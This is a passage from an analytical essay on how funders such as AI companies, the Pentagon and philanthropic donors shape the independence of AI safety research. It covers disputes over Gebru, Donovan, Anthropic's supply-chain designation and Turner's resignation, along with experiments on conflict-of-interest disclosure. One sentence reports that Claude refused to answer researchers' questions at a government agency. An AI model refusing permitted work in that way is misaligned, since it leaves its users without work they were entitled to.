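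Harvard denies this. It said that the Kennedy School requires a faculty member to lead every research project, that Donovan was on the staff rather than the faculty, and that it had tried and failed to find a professor to take over her project. It also said it hadn't fired her. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it wasn't involved in her departure. In 2024 the Chronicle of Higher Education published a long investigation that disputed parts of Donovan's account.

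The timing of the gift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the gift caused anything, since large universities receive donations constantly and many of their researchers leave. Harvard's explanation is plausible, although a rule about faculty leadership could also be a pretext for removing somebody awkward. The case is hard to resolve because the alleged pressure could have existed without any message from Meta. An administrator might have had the kind of worry about a donor that Slaughter expressed in writing about Google, but kept it private.

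### When companies end partnerships

Companies can also end a partnership because their strategy changes. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its paid partnerships with American fact-checkers, who had reviewed posts on its platforms for years. Several said the announcement surprised them. Some had relied on Meta for a large part of their income, even though they were not its employees and had publicly criticized social media companies. Meta's decision followed a political change in Washington rather than a particular fact-check, so the fact-checkers probably could not have kept the partnerships by being more agreeable.

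A safety group that depends on corporate grants runs a similar risk. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the Frontier Model Forum's dwindling safety fund among FAR.AI's main supporters, but the group has several other large funders and should cope. A team whose only grant came from the fund would be much worse off.

### Defense grant terminations

Until 2025 most American academics considered a federal grant safe once they had won it, as long as they did the work and followed the rules. Federal rules already let an agency end a grant that no longer served its priorities, and contracts usually let the government terminate them for its own convenience. But agencies seldom used these powers on researchers in the middle of a project.

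In March 2025 the Pentagon shut down the Minerva Research Initiative and canceled 91 social science studies, on topics such as climate change and migration. The following month the Defense Department sent Cornell University more than 75 stop-work orders during a wider dispute between the university and the Trump administration. Cornell settled in November, agreeing to pay the government $30 million and invest another $30 million in agricultural research in a deal that restored its federal funding.

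Harvard instead sued the administration, which had cut its research money, including defense grants, after the university rejected demands about its hiring, admissions and governance. One of the terminated projects was for a DARPA program on biological threats. A DARPA official had asked for an exception because Harvard's team was the best performer in the program, but the Pentagon ended the grant. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the terminations illegally retaliated against Harvard for exercising its right to free speech, and the government appealed.

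These researchers lost money because of what their university did, or because their whole subject had gone out of favor. A scientist can't protect herself from such cuts by pleasing her program manager, who may support her and be overruled. The cuts are therefore a poor way to influence any particular conclusion. They could still affect what researchers say about politics, and they give university presidents a reason to worry about a professor whose statements might endanger everyone else's grants.

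In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking about public issues. The Pentagon therefore may not drop a researcher because it dislikes her opinions, though enforcing this right requires evidence, a lawyer and enough money to last until the court decides. Other funders don't face this constraint, so a private foundation may lawfully drop a researcher for her opinions, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with John Wentworth.

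### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 four AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It didn't think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it considered mass domestic surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights.

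On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal determination on March 3. It relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

Anthropic won the first case. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had broken one of the laws and had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic lost the second on September 25, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found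 the Pentagon's worry about an unreliable supplier reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority thought the law didn't require malice on Anthropic's part, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had decided first and found his reasons afterwards. They also expect the ruling to discourage other developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic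 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its supply chain.

This dispute is weaker evidence about defense-funded research than it may appear, because Anthropic was selling a product and wanted to restrict how the customer used it. If a researcher reports that a model is unreliable, the Pentagon can still use it. The military also has a legitimate interest in knowing that its software will work during an operation, but that interest doesn't extend to a university's paper on deception.

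Anthropic could also afford to say no. Less than two months after losing in Washington, it raised $81.3 billion by selling shares. The Pentagon contract would have earned it at most about a quarter of one percent of that. A ten-person nonprofit that depended on a DARPA contract could not have paid for two lawsuits, let alone carried on as usual while it waited for the results.

Part of the case bears directly on researchers, because Anthropic's claim that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is a conclusion a safety study might reach, and the California court found that the government had punished the company for speaking about such matters. A professor with a defense grant who has seen what happened to Anthropic may decide not to write a paper with the same conclusion, even though the paper would not restrict anyone's use of a model and the Pentagon might not object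 to it.

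## What funding does to the reputations of funder and researcher

A company that pays a respected critic can gain some credibility from her. She may lose some of her own, because people start to wonder whose side she is on. Both effects can make her say less, even if her contract lets her say anything.

A grant can lend a researcher's credibility to the funder and put her own in doubt, and both effects can discourage her from saying publicly what she thinks of the funder. Suppose an AI company announces a grant with a photograph of the well-known safety professor who won it. If she later calls the company reckless, reporters will treat this as a public falling-out, so she may prefer to complain in private. If she finds that one of the company's safeguards works very well, her colleagues may assume she is returning a favor, so she may leave the finding out of her next talk.

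### Ethics washing

Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when it uses ethics research, advisory boards or published principles to look responsible without changing what it does. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger helped popularize the term in 2019, after serving on a European Commission expert group on AI. He complained that the group had dropped its "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and accused industry of cultivating ethical debates to delay regulation. Earlier that year, Facebook had announced $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich.

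A company gains more from its association with a serious scholar than with a mediocre one, so good research is no defense against this charge. Google's ethical AI team is an example. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google research award in late November 2020. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN story, quotes him as saying he applied because Google seemed to be building a "potentially industry-leading ethical AI team". The good work of Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had made Google's money more attractive to an outside critic.

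Google lost much of that credibility within days of Gebru's departure. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reports that by the morning of December 4, more than 1,400 people, including nearly 600 Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting her. By late March the letter had nearly 2,700 supporters inside the company and over 4,300 outside it. A funder that relies on a researcher's reputation therefore gives her some power over its own. That power is limited, since Google still fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, during the backlash, citing violations of its code of conduct.

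A company that funds ethics research can easily be accused of ethics washing, but it could also be accused of neglect if it funded none. Its reaction to unwelcome research is more informative, so Google's treatment of Gebru's paper is better evidence against the company than its sponsorship of any conference.

### Do outside evaluators make companies look safer?

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, makes a similar charge against evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The adviser argues that they test companies' models at donors' or taxpayers' expense, depend on the companies for access, and end up helping the companies with public relations. Evaluators rarely mention human extinction, and the adviser thinks people take this silence as confirmation from a neutral party that nothing is urgent.

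The adviser also objects that outside testing lets a company carry on until an evaluator shows that a particular model is dangerous, when the burden should be on the company to show that its research is safe. The adviser has an interest in this argument, because it recommends that donors move their money from evaluators to ControlAI.

Defenders of evaluators reply that lawmakers find it easier to require safety tests once somebody knows how to run them. One defender pointed to AI laws in the European Union, California and New York, and said that evaluators' work had often helped to get such rules passed. METR argues that outsiders can't discover some kinds of misbehavior unless they work with the companies. METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack also reflected badly on OpenAI.

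These replies make a good case that evaluations are useful, but a useful evaluation can still give a company more legitimacy than it deserves. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November 2026, it could name four respected organizations before any of them had reported their findings. A reader who remembers only that METR is "working with" OpenAI may feel reassured, although METR has given no assurance. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publicly describing the limits of their work, but a company's announcement will usually reach more people than an evaluator's caveats.

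### Refusing Google's money

On March 10, 2021, Google offered Stark an unconditional $60,000 award to study how companies were introducing AI that supposedly detects emotions. Stark turned it down that Friday in solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell, and said so publicly. Google told CNN that it had given more than 6,500 academic and research grants over 15 years, and that he was the first person to refuse one.

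That record understates how often researchers refuse funding, because those who object to a company don't usually apply for its money. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he could no longer accept its funding. The FAccT conference, which Gebru had helped to found, suspended Google's sponsorship. In May, Queer in AI, Black in AI and Widening NLP also ended their sponsorship from Google. According to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021), Queer in AI had received $20,000 from the company in the previous year and Widening NLP $15,000.

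These sums are trivial for Google but matter to a small volunteer group. Stark could refuse because his department had enough money, and he pointed out that many others couldn't afford to. A public refusal is good evidence that someone has other options, so it would be unfair to treat a colleague's acceptance as a sign of weaker principles.

### What AI professionals think of Pentagon money

The best-known survey of attitudes to defense funding is *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The title quotes two respondents' reasons for and against working on Pentagon AI projects. Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 responses (4%).

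Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. A majority said they would be more willing if the money were only for basic research. Willingness also depended heavily on the kind of project. Among those asked about a hypothetical contract to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those asked about headsets to make American soldiers more effective. Each of those groups had only about 20 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

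Few respondents chose negative reactions from peers as a compelling reason to avoid Pentagon work. They worried much more about how the military would use what they built. This suggests that conscience kept more of them away than stigma did, although people may not like to admit that they care what their colleagues think.

Only 4% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and their views may have been quite different from those of the people who didn't. Aiken and colleagues call their results only a first step. The respondents were also company employees rather than academic safety researchers, and they answered in spring 2020, long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The survey is decent evidence that AI professionals weren't united against defense money, but it can't show what share of safety researchers would accept it now.

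### Whom researchers trust

A funder can improve a researcher's standing with one audience and damage it with another. Of the 75 people who answered a question on trust in the CSET survey, more than three-quarters had at least a fair amount of confidence in academia to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority had that much confidence in the US military or American technology companies. In a 2018 survey of the American public, however, the military ranked second, behind only university researchers. A Pentagon grant might therefore hurt a professor's reputation in her department but improve it with the public.

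Baobao Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a group closer to academic safety researchers. In 2019 they heard from 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, about 17% of those they contacted. These researchers had high trust in scientific and international organizations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries and Facebook. They overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, such as logistics.

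Researchers may not trust a funding agency to the same degree as its parent institution. Most of the CSET respondents who rated government agencies viewed DARPA favorably, even though few trusted the military as a whole. Researchers who worry about their reputation could find a DARPA grant much easier to defend than an Army contract, although both come from the Pentagon.

### The argument over AICRAFT

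When AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, its small DARPA-funded alignment project, one reader replied that an AI safety forum shouldn't welcome such a request. The reader, self-described as strongly anti-war, thought militaries were about the worst organizations to trust with AI. They compared the advertisement to an oil company visiting an environmental conference to recruit help with greener drilling. They believed an AI that obeys a military isn't safe unless it also has firm moral principles.

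AE Studio's Vaiana replied that AICRAFT was basic science and that the objection would hold only if all basic alignment research should stop. Another defender argued that the Pentagon will build AI whether or not safety researchers help, so a boycott would only make its systems less safe. On this view, people who refuse are putting their own "clean hands" ahead of everyone else's safety.

This argument is persuasive about systems that the military would field anyway. But AE Studio also claimed in its advertisement that the military can't deploy AI that pursues hidden goals or behaves unpredictably. If so, alignment research could remove an obstacle to deployment, and refusing to do it could delay some systems as well as make others worse. The defender is right that feeling innocent doesn't change what the Pentagon builds, but helping could still do harm.

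Possible applicants could also see from the exchange how colleagues might react. AICRAFT's $1,000 stipend is little compensation for having to argue about whether one is complicit in war. Such arguments would hardly bother researchers who already work with the military, but those with doubts might decide not to apply, leaving AE Studio fewer skeptics to choose from.

### Alex Turner's resignation from Google DeepMind

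Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026, after Google agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon. Google paid his salary, so he objected to his employer's customer rather than to the source of a research grant.

Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight and sent it to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He says senior policy staff never answered him. About 600 employees reportedly signed a petition against classified work. According to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, the contract states that the system isn't intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

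Turner's main argument is about credibility. In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and other senior figures pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks signatories should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer stand by it, or quit. If they stay and say nothing, he argues, people will learn that safety advocates won't act even when a company crosses their clearest line, and will take their next promise less seriously.

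Employees who stay usually say they can influence the company from inside. Turner replies that those who objected didn't win a single binding restriction. That is strong evidence that they had little influence over this contract, though he concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Resigning didn't change the contract either, and it left Google with one fewer internal critic. A syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit follows its account of the resignation with a Google spokesperson's statement that keeping users safe remains the company's top priority, but the quoted statement doesn't mention weapons.

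Turner also criticizes people who had no job at Google to lose. He writes that Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed on stage to push his professional association to support AI companies against government coercion. Russell promised a poll of its members, but according to Turner, neither a statement nor a poll appeared. The appendix to Turner's longer post, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, discusses the objection that such people were saving their political capital. Turner's account can't establish that this was their reason, but if it was, they were protecting their reputation with officials, and that concern can restrain even a scientist who has never taken government money.

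He gave up his salary, declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account, so it is hard to argue that he quit for personal gain. In October another DeepMind employee, research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

### Do donors fund one ideological network?

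Critics of philanthropic funding often argue that it supports a single worldview. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a set of related ideologies with roots in eugenics, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They apply this analysis both to people racing to build such systems and to many who warn about them.

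This reputation can hurt researchers with officials as well as with academics. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping fund AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and presented them as part of a billionaire's network. That December, leaders of the House science committee from both parties complained to the National Institute of Standards and Technology that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential. Officials with that impression could dismiss a researcher's sound result before reading her paper.

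One answer to the claim that people in AI safety form a network taking orders from one ideology is that they would presumably argue less if they did. They disagree about nearly everything except the importance of the problem. NDTV Profit describes AI safety as a coalition of camps with sometimes clashing priorities, some focused on whether models do what they should and others on existential risk. ControlAI's adviser considers METR's line of work harmful and wants donors to stop funding it.

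The researcher Rishub Jain's experience also suggests that donors do more than repeat the companies' views. At DeepMind he studied whether humans and AI together could oversee models better than AI alone. The benefit turned out to be modest, his colleagues thought the idea had little more to offer, and he left the safety team. Coefficient Giving later encouraged him to expand a small grant request into something more ambitious. He and a co-founder have since raised $6.5 million for a nonprofit to pursue the idea.

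Disagreement about methods is fairly weak evidence of intellectual independence. Jain's co-founder says they want to oversee models that may be a thousand times better than today's, an aim that fits Coefficient's view of the future very well. ControlAI and METR disagree about how to respond to catastrophic risk, but both worry about it. Safety researchers have a good answer to the claim that they all think alike, but a weaker one to the claim that they share a premise few of their funders would pay them to attack.

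Personal ties add to the suspicion. In the debate over evaluators, one commenter argued that evaluators can't be truly independent of AI companies because they belong to the same social circle. Another replied that he had lived with people he disagreed with and would say so publicly. Sharing a house is some evidence of shared views, but reading a researcher's work is a much better way to judge it.

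The stigma may also make some safety researchers less candid about why they do the work, because they fear looking like part of a movement. ControlAI's adviser claims that evaluation groups appeal to people who worry about extinction but don't want to say so in public.

### Do readers discount industry-funded research?

Medical researchers have tested whether a funding label changes how readers judge a study. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed 269 American internists summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs. The summaries described trials of low, medium or high quality, and either mentioned no funder, credited the NIH, or credited a drug company and disclosed the lead author's financial involvement.

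The physicians recognized the better trials. But when a trial was labeled as industry-funded, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in the results, and were about half as willing to prescribe the drug as when the label said the NIH had funded it. Because the experimenters assigned the labels at random, real differences in quality can't explain this.

Two later experiments found no such effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real industry-funded trials, with or without the funding information. Naming the company changed their average confidence by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, well within the margin of error, though the study was designed to detect only a large effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink,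 Smulders and colleagues asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate a fictitious trial. It scored 4.64 out of 10 for credibility with a disclosure of industry funding and 4.76 without one, although the psychiatrists strongly agreed that drug companies can influence results.

The difference may come from how much the readers were thinking about funding. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that Kesselheim's participants knew the study was about funding disclosure. They also rated three trials each, so they could compare funding labels. The French and Dutch doctors rated one trial each and didn't know what the researchers were testing. Readers seem able to discount industry funding when something draws their attention to it, but may not do so in their ordinary reading.

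Nobody appears to have run a well-known version of this experiment with AI safety papers. It would be easy to show machine learning researchers the same evaluation with the funder listed as OpenAI, DARPA, Coefficient Giving or NSF.

Some discount is reasonable, because sponsored trials do reach favorable conclusions more often. But it should depend on the result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being safe, and an independent evaluator reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. A company-funded evaluator leans towards good news, passing 90% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. These numbers are invented, but they give the following probabilities:

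| Verdict | Independent evaluator | Company-funded evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe": chance the model is safe | 80% | 69% |
| "Unsafe": chance the model is unsafe | 80% | 86% |

Readers should trust a company-funded evaluator more when it fails the company's model than when it passes it. A general stigma against company money would lead readers to discount both verdicts, even though a failing verdict is the warning that deserves the most attention.

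### Does stigma protect researchers?

Stigma can protect independence by punishing funders for bad behavior. Google lost sponsorships, applicants and goodwill after it fired Gebru and Mitchell, and other companies could see what happened. Stigma also gives researchers a reason to demand better terms, since they will have to defend the money to their colleagues. It has neither effect if people don't know about the funding. In the CSET survey, only 17% of respondents said they always knew who funded the projects they worked on.

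Stigma against accepting a funder's money drives away the critics the funder most needs to hear from. Suppose 100 researchers might accept a company's grants, and 30 of them are critical of it. If public disapproval deters half of the critics and a tenth of the others, 15 critics and 63 others remain, and the critics' share falls from 30% to 19%. The company's grantees then look friendlier to it, which seems to confirm that its money corrupts people, so even more critics stay away. The same can happen to a Pentagon program or a safety team at Google.

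Stigma gives a company a reason to treat its critics better only if people attach the stigma to the company's conduct rather than to its money in general. Stark and the three diversity groups set conditions that Google could have met. Stark told Google that he might work with it again once its leaders had addressed the harm they had caused. The groups wanted Google to allow research critical of its products, among other changes.

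## Safeguards and the influence they remove

Stigma protects researchers only when people know who is paying and care about it. Universities, journals and funders also use formal safeguards, most commonly disclosure of financial interests.

Disclosure stops any kind of funder from staying hidden. If Epoch AI had been free to reveal OpenAI's role in FrontierMath from the start, the mathematicians who wrote its problems could have decided whether they still wanted to help. But a researcher who discloses a grant can still lose it, so the funder can still influence the researcher in other ways.

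### When disclosure makes advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase the bias it warns about. In their first experiment, students saw a jar of coins from three feet away for about ten seconds and earned more for guessing its value accurately. They first received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had examined the jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30.

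Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. In one group with this conflict, a note in large, bold type under the suggestion told the estimator about it. Cain's dissertation gives the averages for six jars, whose true average value was $18.16:

| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
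| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators seemed to discount the advice a little more after the warning, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Their average guess in the last column is almost exactly right, but only because people tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses. Individual guesses were further from the truth, and estimators earned less.

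In a second experiment, on house prices, estimators had much better information but again earned less when the adviser disclosed a conflict. Sah later repeated the experiment and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. Disclosure had little or no detectable effect on the estimators' guesses, but when she combined the two studies, it left estimators financially worse off.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two explanations for why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which is called moral licensing. Follow-up studies supported the second explanation more clearly, since some advisers responded to disclosure by toning down their advice.

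Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers gained only if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people advised to choose it, 52% did so when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Those told about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that rejecting it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt.

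In the experiments, that pressure weakened when people chose in private or learned of the conflict from someone else, so it should hardly affect someone reading a safety paper alone. It could matter more to an official whom an evaluator briefs in person. Moral licensing seems the bigger risk for research, because an author who has written "funded by OpenAI" may feel that readers can allow for any bias themselves. But the experiments involved coins and houses, and their results may not apply to scientific papers.

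Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. They argue that real conflicts usually work through honest people who persuade themselves. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection fits AI safety well, where a company-funded evaluator can sincerely believe that a test was hard enough. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that the effect of disclosure depended on whether people thought the setting called for putting clients or themselves first. Scientists have strong norms of honesty, so disclosure may work better among them than among students in a coin-jar experiment.

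Evidence from medicine is mixed too. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic. But a federal law on drug companies' payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment, and led companies to pay more to fewer doctors. If AI researchers reacted the same way, those uneasy about company money would stop taking it and the rest would become more dependent on it.

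Disclosure is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and other safeguards are hard to check without it. But a university or journal may settle for a disclosure form when it could have removed the conflict of interest.

### Publication rights, caps and long grants

A guaranteed right to publish removes the funder's power to block or rewrite a paper. It is most useful against companies and defense agencies, since donors seldom seem to want a veto. It works less well when the evidence is confidential. The assessors inside OpenAI, for example, can reach an unfavorable conclusion but be unable to publish the facts that support it. A funder who dislikes a paper can also still refuse the next grant.

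The American Association of University Professors has long held that academics can take industry money as long as they keep control of academic matters, including what they publish. The philosopher Craig Callender argues in *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?* that this is not enough, because a funder can still pick people whose methods or topics already suit it. On this view, the right to publish protects individual researchers from the funder but does little to limit the funder's influence on the field as a whole.

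Limiting each funder's share of a group's income reduces the damage if one of them withdraws. This safeguards mainly against large donors, but it would also work against a company or a defense agency. A single group can adopt GiveWell's 20% cap if it has enough other supporters, but the whole field of AI safety could not. According to Manifund's 2026 estimates, donors other than Coefficient Giving will provide about $852 million. If every group limited Coefficient to 20% of its income, Coefficient could give away at most $213 million of its expected $1 billion, however the other donors distributed their money. The field would depend less on Coefficient but lose at least $787 million in research funding. A strict cap therefore makes sense only for groups whose independence is especially valuable, such as evaluators.

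Multi-year unrestricted support has fewer drawbacks. It lets researchers change their questions, and a group with a five-year grant has to worry about renewal only once every five years instead of every year. But the worry returns in the last year, with more money at stake. The funder may also fail to make promised payments, as FTX's grantees discovered.

An endowment removes the need to renew a grant, but it requires a lot of money. Coefficient has awarded Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. An endowment of $70 million that paid out 4% a year would provide $2.8 million annually, close to what Redwood spent in 2024. Redwood would no longer depend on Coefficient's opinion of its work, but it could not grow much. A donor who expects transformative AI soon would consider this a very poor use of the money, which is a reasonable view if that expectation is correct.

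A researcher who takes no money from a funder is free of that funder's financial leverage. METR's rule against taking money from AI companies removes this leverage, but METR still needs the companies' models and records. A funder that is refused can also support less critical researchers instead.

### OpenAI's money in the Alignment Project

Under arm's-length funding, researchers can take money from a funder with a stake in their research without dealing with that funder directly, because someone else selects the recipients and oversees their work. The best current example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, the British grant program that AISI runs.

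OpenAI announced on February 19, 2026 that it would give the project $7.5 million, Business Today reported. That was about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of a fund of just over £27 million. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that AISI directs the funding. It also says that OpenAI's money does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and only allows the project to fund more proposals from a large pool that experts had already reviewed.

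This claim is more credible because OpenAI joined after the reviews and so could not easily have shaped them. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. A grantee who criticizes OpenAI has no program manager at the company to placate, and OpenAI can't withdraw the grant without raising it with a government body.

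The fund itself still depends somewhat on its donors. Without OpenAI's contribution, it would have had to drop about 12 average-sized projects, so its organizers have a reason to keep OpenAI happy before asking for more. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the other backers. The fund also offers grantees cloud computing and API credits, which pay for using a company's models over the internet. A researcher who builds an experiment around those credits may need the company's service long after the grant ends.

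The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also needs the companies for its own work. Its recruitment pitch on the same page mentions "priority access to top models", and its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI stands between OpenAI and the researchers, but it has its own reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The expert advisers it has named to guide the project's research focus include Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Kolter is well qualified to advise on machine learning, and there is no sign that he favored OpenAI, but an arm's-length fund would be better off without an OpenAI board member as an adviser.

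The project's future is uncertain too. Government Technology reported that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but the project's page now describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to make other academic grants. Grantees are fairly safe from OpenAI's displeasure during their projects but can't count on that protection afterwards.

### NSF's programs with Amazon and Open Philanthropy

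NSF tried similar arrangements in the United States with a company and a donor. In 2019, NSF and Amazon agreed to commit up to $10 million each over three years to research on fairness in AI, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. NSF wrote in its program description that Amazon "will not play a role in the selection of proposals for award", as AIwire (2019) reported. Skeptics remained concerned because Amazon had an obvious stake in how people define and test fairness.

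The worry about Amazon's influence is reasonable even if the company never saw a proposal. Amazon helped decide to create a large program on fairness rather than, say, one on working conditions in automated warehouses, so professors who wanted the money had to write about fairness.

The later program, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), was a partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to research projects. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. If all of Open Philanthropy's grant went into those awards, it made up a little under half of the total.

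Amazon and Open Philanthropy each provided a large share of the money and let NSF, a civilian agency, run the competition. Amazon had products that researchers might criticize, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly had a view about which dangers deserved attention. That makes Amazon the greater threat to results, and NSF's promise about selection addressed part of that threat. Open Philanthropy had influence mostly by getting the program started, which a rule about selection can't undo.

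NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the listed award budgets include only NSF's portion and that Amazon provided additional funding. Someone who saw a project's budget but not the notice could easily mistake a jointly funded grant for a purely public one.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in India provide the best evidence that changing who pays an assessor can change what the assessor reports. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors. They often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements properly, which suggests some auditors weren't taking them.

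Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
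- An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

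Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly about the plants in the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones doesn't explain the improvement. Auditors who would distort a report for a paying client could evidently write an accurate one when the client couldn't fire them and someone might check their work.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one mattered, though they have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. Their results therefore don't show that a central pool is enough without the checks. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results from a separate test that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited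 more violations, but the extra visits did not significantly reduce pollution.

### What AI evaluation could copy

AI evaluation could copy the central pool most easily. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. If each leading company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, it would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

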